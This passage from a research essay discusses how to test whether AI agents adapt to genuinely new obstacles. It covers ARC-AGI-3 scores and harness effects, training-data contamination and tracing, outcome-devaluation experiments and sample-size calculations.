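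Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both got very low scores, but for rather different reasons. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and follow it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but often failed to act on the correct one. In the game ar25, where pieces move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 described the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

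### What each harness preserves

Some of this confusion came from the software around the models. OpenAI examined a later model's attempts, those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

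A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 pictures. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes people about 50 actions. A model that took as many actions could therefore lose the level's first pictures before finishing it.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. One kept the model's reasoning in its context, and the other, compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Together they raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

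Memory matters this much because a model with fixed weights can learn from an attempt only through its context. If the harness removes every trace of a failure, the model is just as likely to try the same thing again, much like Gumaan's small model without a record of its failed steps.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in a high score, and it recommends its own programming interface to other developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. In September, though, ARC Prize began publishing results from both harnesses.

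Discarding a model's reasoning between moves puts it at a disadvantage, because the people who set the baseline could remember their plans from one move to the next. But the Standard harness lets a model write notes, and deciding what to write down is part of learning a game. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in compact symbols of its own.

ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

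| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, effort made hardly any difference. In the Standard harness, less effort generally meant a lower score, but Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. If so, this would be further evidence that performance depends most on whether the model keeps its thoughts from one move to the next.

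The adapter contains no hints about any particular game, unlike harnesses that people design around the games. ARC Prize tested one such harness, which researchers at Duke University had built while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game and left it at 0% on another. Some of the strategy in that case came from the researchers, whereas the adapter preserved only what Astra had produced while playing.

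The large gain from preserving Astra's reasoning suggests that it was working out much of the solution to the hidden games as it played. If it had memorised the solutions, it should have needed less help remembering what it had just discovered. However, a model might also need memory to keep its place in a plan it had already learned.

### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that makes this process easier to inspect. The model writes its understanding of a game as a program, which takes the current picture o_t, an action a_t and any information z_t carried over from earlier moves, and predicts what will follow:

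(ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t).

The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions. In one example from the game ls20, the program correctly predicts the results of 138 of 139 moves. It gets one wrong because it predicts that a symbol will stay orange, but the symbol turns blue. The model adds a rule about markers that change colour, and the revised program predicts all 139 results correctly.

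The model can then search inside the program for a way to win, which uses up no actions in the game itself. In the same example, a search through 795 game states found a 15-move plan. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction.

With Claude Fable 5, Schema completed all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. It scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% when the same model used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which also lets it keep notes and run programs. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema, up from 45.4% with Claude Code.

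Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The complete harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 59.2% without the planning tools, to 58.8% with ordinary prose instead of a program, and to 62.3% without the check against past moves.

The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from no longer stopping when a prediction failed. In one level of ls20, the model assumed refuelling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, it took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

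Schema therefore supplies some of the control itself. The model wrote and revised the rules, but the harness made sure it detected when they were wrong. Someone who saw only the complete system's score might think the model readily abandons failing plans, which it largely failed to do without that check. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to put their knowledge to use. Their results support this if checking a theory against the evidence counts as part of the harness's contribution.

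They also tested Schema on *MazeBench*, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. In one room, GPT-6 Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a different icy room, added the layout to its program and found a route of 38 moves to a gem. Every move turned out as predicted. Sliding on ice is common in video games, so the rule was probably familiar, but the route also depended on a layout the model had discovered in the game.

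### How long a game stays new

Whether a test is new depends on what a particular model has already learned, so a test can stop being new. ARC Prize thinks this happened to its earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. While checking Gemini 3, the foundation saw the model correctly refer to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or the name of the test. The model had evidently already learned the format.

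The official tests used hidden puzzles, but a developer who knows the format can have a model generate similar ones, solve them and check the solutions, and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may differ little from those the model has trained on. ARC Prize believes that training of this kind has affected both earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it.

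To reduce the problem, ARC-AGI-3 makes only a small and deliberately unrepresentative sample of its games public. The hidden games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games for its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Schema's 99.2% is a score on public games, whose rules Schema's designers could study.

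The semi-private games are safer, but to test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send them through the developer's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. It reserves another 55 games, the fully private set, for its contest.

Zeng and colleagues list the models' training-data cut-offs alongside their scores. The games came out in March 2026. Among models with earlier cut-offs, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the semi-private set in the official harness, at 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, with a cut-off in April, scored 62.7%, and Claude Opus 5, with one in May, scored 30.2%. The gap is suspicious, but later models are also usually more capable, so the dates alone can't show whether exposure to the games helped.

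Other results suggest that exposure to the full public release wasn't necessary. Claude Fable 5's cut-off was in January 2026, yet it completed every public game with Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cut-off was in February, scored 96.7%. Three games, probably including ls20, had been public since the preview in July 2025, but these models are very unlikely to have seen the other 22 in text from the web.

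But we can't tell from a cut-off date what a developer used for reinforcement learning. A company could have commissioned thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and kept them private. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting. It tries to keep systems prepared specially for the test off its official leaderboard, but outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training.

Faisal reports that the winning system in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, although all the winning entries had to run offline. The same team's earlier entry, which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for the contest, used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. Systems designed for this kind of game can evidently do well on games their designers haven't seen, so a similar score from a general model might also come partly from practice.

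A model that stops exploring very quickly may have prior knowledge of the game. Besides its human baselines, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions each game takes once the player knows the rules. A newcomer should need more, because they have to use some actions to find out what the keys do. A model that comes close to the minimum from its first move has probably seen the game, or something very like it, before. With the adapter, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Comparing its actions with the minimum on each level would reveal more about prior knowledge.

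Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, whereas ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, remained difficult until 2024. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores on any of these tests should be reported with a date, because one model may have to explore a game that the next can play using moves it has already practised.

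### What a high score rules out

A high score on the hidden games is strong evidence against a fixed repertoire, as long as the games didn't leak. The agent has to finish level after level without being told the rules, and in too few actions to try everything. Lucky wins like the one in ka59 can't explain a high score either, since a mistaken theory would usually fail on the later levels, which carry the most weight. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

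This performance wouldn't be replay even if the model had trained on many similar games. It might have practised pressing each key, comparing pictures and looking for a target, much as Lampinen's agents learned from an expert how to experiment. But it would still have to use what it found in the new game, and training wouldn't have supplied the sequence of moves that solved a late level. The model's skill might not extend far beyond games on small grids, though, so after such practice we can infer less from its score about how it handles unfamiliar situations in general.

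The games also don't test how an agent responds when a rule it has learned stops holding. ARC Prize acknowledges that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. Later levels add rules, but a player can mostly rely on what it has already learned. Agents in the hidden-rule tests struggled when a rule they had discovered no longer held, and an agent could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still be slow to notice such a change.

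The final score also doesn't separate what an agent learned in a game from what it already knew. An experimenter could measure how much the agent relies on what it learned by starting it on the fifth level with its memory of the first four erased, or replaced with its memory of a different game, and counting the extra actions it needs.

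## How the tests compare and how to combine them

The table compares eight of the experiments. Its last column gives the explanation an experimenter could drop if the agent did well.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | What was new | Control for ability | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal puzzles, Lampinen and colleagues | Which variables affect the outcome | Available actions, way of exploring | Particular links, new to training | Score compared with the best possible | Fixed repertoire |
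| Taxi detours, Vafa and colleagues | Some of the model's turns | Streets, destination | Detours, new to training except for the random-walk model | Rides without detours | Fixed repertoire |
| Changed rules, Wu and colleagues | One stated rule | Kind of reasoning | Rules rare in training, not absent | Easy questions about the rule | Recall of the usual answers |
| Hidden rules, Wang and colleagues | The rule, partway through | Setting, possible responses | Particular rules, new to training | Score before the change | Fixed repertoire |
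| Useless key, Arghal and colleagues | Whether a door needs the key | Goal, rules of the grid | New to the strategy | Grid where the key is needed | A script of fetching every key |
| Broken assumptions, Singh and colleagues | One fact about the computer | Instructions, standard of success | New to the strategy | Original task, and the change announced | Fixed repertoire |
| Planted solutions, Engländer and colleagues | Help added | The task | New to the strategy | Agents told to use the solution | A plan followed whatever turns up |
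| Unfamiliar games, ARC Prize | The whole game | Screen, controls | New to training at release | None for the model; human action counts set the scale | Fixed repertoire, and selection among complete learned routes |

Most of these tests can rule out a fixed repertoire, but only the unfamiliar games do much to rule out selection among learned routes. An experimenter can rule out a fixed repertoire by breaking the usual route and checking that the agent's behaviour changes with what it finds. Ruling out selection also requires knowing which routes the agent learned. Lampinen and Vafa knew the learned routes because they trained their own models, but those models could do very little else. Singh and Engländer tested agents that can do real work on a computer, but outsiders can't list everything such agents have practised.

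No test in the table can rule out route construction. An agent that succeeds with a familiar remedy might have built a new route if it had needed one, and an agent that fails might have lacked a skill unrelated to adapting. Failure is evidence against route construction only if the agent has been shown to have the skills that the new route requires. Announcing the change, as Singh and colleagues did, is one way to check this.

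The changed-rule tests differ from the others because nothing fails along the way. A model that adds in base 9 answers in one go, so the result is evidence about where its answers come from, but not about whether it responds to feedback. The taxi detours do test whether a model responds to a forced turn, but they never require a new kind of turn.

All eight experiments also keep the value of the outcome the same while changing how the agent can reach it.

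### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists who study animals use a test called outcome devaluation, which changes the outcome instead. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food worthless to the rat, for example by making the rat ill after it eats the food. They then give the lever back, deliver no food, and count how often the rat presses. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, and carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

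The rat falls ill away from the lever, so it can't learn that pressing has bad results, and the test delivers no food, so it can't discover the food's lower value by pressing. If it presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever brings food and that the food is no longer worth having.

The same action can pass this test at one stage of training and fail it at another. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes findings, dating back to Adams and Dickinson's 1981 work, that animals cut back on pressing after moderate training but often kept pressing after extensive training.

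Devaluation would fill a gap in the tests of language models. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements a model takes as a sign of goal pursuit, but they admit this number can't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour. Devaluation would make the whole task pointless, rather than just one step as in the grid without a door.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) adapts the procedure to language model agents. Two identical copies of an agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, for example by no longer rewarding it in a separate phase and letting the agent find out, or by telling the agent. Neither copy would receive feedback during the test. If long training creates habits, only the copy that trained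 at length should keep responding.

Schulz and Scheuber propose this experiment and say that nobody has run it. They also report an audit of 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained models included a test that ruled out extrapolation from the training text.

Schulz and Scheuber also tested that possibility on one published result. GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers how a person who had read these texts would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4's scores can't show whether it had entered some anxious state or was continuing the text in the expected way.

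Devaluation could have the same problem. Many stories and emails describe people dropping a task once it no longer matters, and an agent may stop because such passages usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber accept this and rely most on a further step, in which the experimenter switches off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. They concede that current models rarely have such cleanly separable parts.

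The behavioural result would still be useful, because if the agent stops, its action depends on what the outcome is worth, wherever it learned to stop. But an agent that stops when told to may only be following an instruction, so it would be better to let it come across evidence that the outcome has lost its value. The rainfall agent, for example, might find a page explaining that the rain gauge in Leeds was broken all last year. If it kept looking for the figures, it would seem to be acting from habit, although it could also have inferred that the user wanted the chart anyway.

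### Showing that a change is new to training

Devaluation doesn't reveal where a route came from. Searching the training data might, and the developers of a few open models have published theirs. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, which checks a model's output against its complete training corpus. SimpleTrace follows the method introduced in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It finds the longest stretches of output that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps those made up of the least likely words, and retrieves documents that contain them. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the searchable corpus holds about six trillion tokens.

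SimpleTrace reliably finds verbatim matches in the training data. In a check with 360 passages from that data, it found every passage and the source document for 357 of them. But it can't find paraphrases, and a short match is little evidence that a sentence occurs in the training data. Sentences that did not occur there still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and sometimes as many as 49. The OLMoTrace paper also warns against treating a matching document as the cause of the output.

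Searching for exact wording misses paraphrases, which is a serious limitation for the study of agents, because a route is a pattern of actions and people can describe the same workaround in many ways. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how much such a search can overlook in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which teach the solution to a test problem in different words. One test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did this with different names and a different method.

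They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data. Even so, they found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

Such duplicates can also help a model solve problems that have no duplicates in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded items from half of a reasoning test called MuSR, at about the rate they estimate for real training data. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. A model may therefore have practised something very similar to a test item even if the item is absent from its training data.

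Developers' own filtering doesn't guarantee that the training data is free of test items. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers concentrated on removing test items from the middle stage of training, because memorisation seems strongest near the end. But Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the model's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected the error.

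Some training data is designed to teach adaptive behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models whose pretraining data includes about 290 million machine-written documents on planning, with topics such as risks, timelines and limited budgets. The data also includes 8.1 million tutoring dialogues between two language models, which the developers produced to show how a solver spots an error and revises an attempt. In most of these dialogues the student's first answer was accepted, so they contain fewer revisions than their number suggests. Training on this material still gives a model many examples of the general pattern of diagnosing a failure and trying something else.

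Even with these models, an outsider can't search all the training data. The developers don't redistribute some of the public and multilingual sources, and anyone who wants the data from the later stages has to run the published programs that generate it. The regenerated text would presumably differ in wording from the data used in training.

An experimenter can avoid much of this trouble by generating the decisive fact after training, separately for each run, as with the six random letters in the notice. The general pattern may still be familiar to the model. Stranger rules reduce that risk but make the task harder.

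Games that appear after a model's training cut-off offer a weaker guarantee of novelty. A new game may be a semantic duplicate of an old one, and it stops being new once later models train on it.

Schulz and Scheuber's forecasting method could add some evidence. An experimenter could show a different model everything the agent saw up to the obstacle and ask what the agent will do next. If that model can't predict the detour, the detour is less likely to be an ordinary continuation of the text. A correct prediction would be harder to interpret, because a capable model might have worked out the detour itself.

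### One experiment with eight conditions

A better experiment would vary the obstacle, the feedback and the announcement together. Suppose the rainfall agent can never reach its usual data file. In half the runs, the obstacle is familiar. It has one of four common causes, such as a moved file or a missing password, each with its own well-known remedy.

In the other half, the obstacle is invented. The agent has seen four coloured notices, each with six random letters. The file is now in a folder whose name comes from changing the letters on one notice by a made-up rule, such as moving every other letter two places along the alphabet. The experimenter draws a new rule for each run, and the agent can work it out beforehand from practice folders.

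After its first failure, the agent gets a report. A true report names the actual cause or the colour of the right notice, while a false report names one of the other three causes or colours. All later reports are true, so the agent can still finish the task. In half of the runs, the instructions also include the correct cause or colour from the start, without explaining what to do about it.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The table shows how often the agent's first attempt after the report should succeed. It assumes ideal agents, including a fixed-repertoire agent that picks one of the four familiar remedies at random. Each cell gives the prediction without an announcement, then with one.

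| Obstacle and first report | Fixed repertoire | Feedback-guided selection | Route construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, true | 25% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Familiar, false | 25% / 25% | 0% / 0–100% | 0% / 0–100% |
| Invented, true | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Invented, false | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0–100% |

The ranges appear where the announcement contradicts the report, because the result then depends on which one the agent believes.

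Familiar obstacles distinguish a fixed repertoire from selection and construction, since only an agent with a fixed repertoire does equally well after true and false reports. They can't distinguish selection from construction, which requires the invented obstacle with a true report. An agent that had learned a general habit of working out naming rules would count as constructing a route in that test, because the habit alone wouldn't give it the folder's name.

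Falsifying the report matters because an agent can receive feedback, and even write that it has changed its mind, without acting on either. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), an audit of research on embodied agents such as robots, likewise argues that the presence of a feedback signal or an internal revision is not enough to show that either regulated behaviour.

Real agents will fall somewhere between these predictions. An agent might check a false report against what it can see on the site and do better than 0%. If announcing the change raises success when the reports are true, the agent was able to deal with the obstacle but had trouble identifying it. To control for ability, the experimenter could first give the agent a notice and a rule and ask for the folder's name. If the agent can't answer, its failure with the invented obstacle isn't evidence against route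 construction.

One could also add devaluation by letting the agent discover, in some further runs, that the rain gauge was broken. It should discover this before trying any remedy, so that giving up can't be a reaction to repeated failure.

### How many tasks it would take

Small differences in success rates need a lot of tasks. For two separate groups, the standard formula for the number of tasks in each is

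n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A fall from 80% to 65% requires about 138 independent tasks per condition, or 1,104 for all eight. To test whether a fall is 15 points larger in one setting than in another, one needs roughly twice as many per condition.

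Repeating a task is a poor substitute for adding a new one. If the experimenter runs each task ten times and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those ten runs provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). But a model with fixed weights and an empty context retains nothing from earlier runs, so the experimenter can compare conditions on the same task, which usually reduces the number of tasks needed.

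An incident report can't settle the question, because it records one run in which nobody varied the obstacle, the feedback or the announcement to see whether the agent would have acted differently.

### An objection to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard would doubt that even this experiment could measure goal-directedness objectively. Their strongest argument is that the same behaviour often fits several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A score for goal-directedness therefore depends on which description the experimenter chose. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

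They don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and gave the weights to a classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. The taxi model's compass, by contrast, was in its activations, and editing it changed where the taxi went.

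The argument about descriptions is harder to answer, and it clearly affects devaluation. Suppose the agent keeps collecting rainfall figures after reading that the gauge is broken. It is acting from habit if its goal was an accurate chart, but it is still pursuing its goal if that goal was to do what the user asked. The experimenter could devalue the user's request as well, but someone could always propose another goal behind that one.

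Dependence on feedback is a narrower matter. Take runs with the same familiar obstacle, and let X be one possible cause and Y another. One can then measure

D = P(agent tries the remedy for X | report names X) − P(agent tries the remedy for X | report names Y).

Without an announcement, D is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ideal agent with a fixed repertoire and 1 − 0 = 1 for the ideal agent with feedback-guided selection. The calculation makes no assumption about the agent's goal, so two experimenters who disagreed about that goal would get the same D from the same runs.

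They would have to agree on which commands count as the remedy for X, and D might differ in another environment. But people who run drug trials also have to choose a dose and a measure of recovery, and can fix those choices before they see the results. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

Their objection is stronger against claims of route construction, because whether a route is new depends on how finely one describes it. The same problem arose with the defective rat in the maze. Here, the route is certainly new if the description includes the folder's name, but not if it mentions only the very old habit of testing a rule on a few examples.
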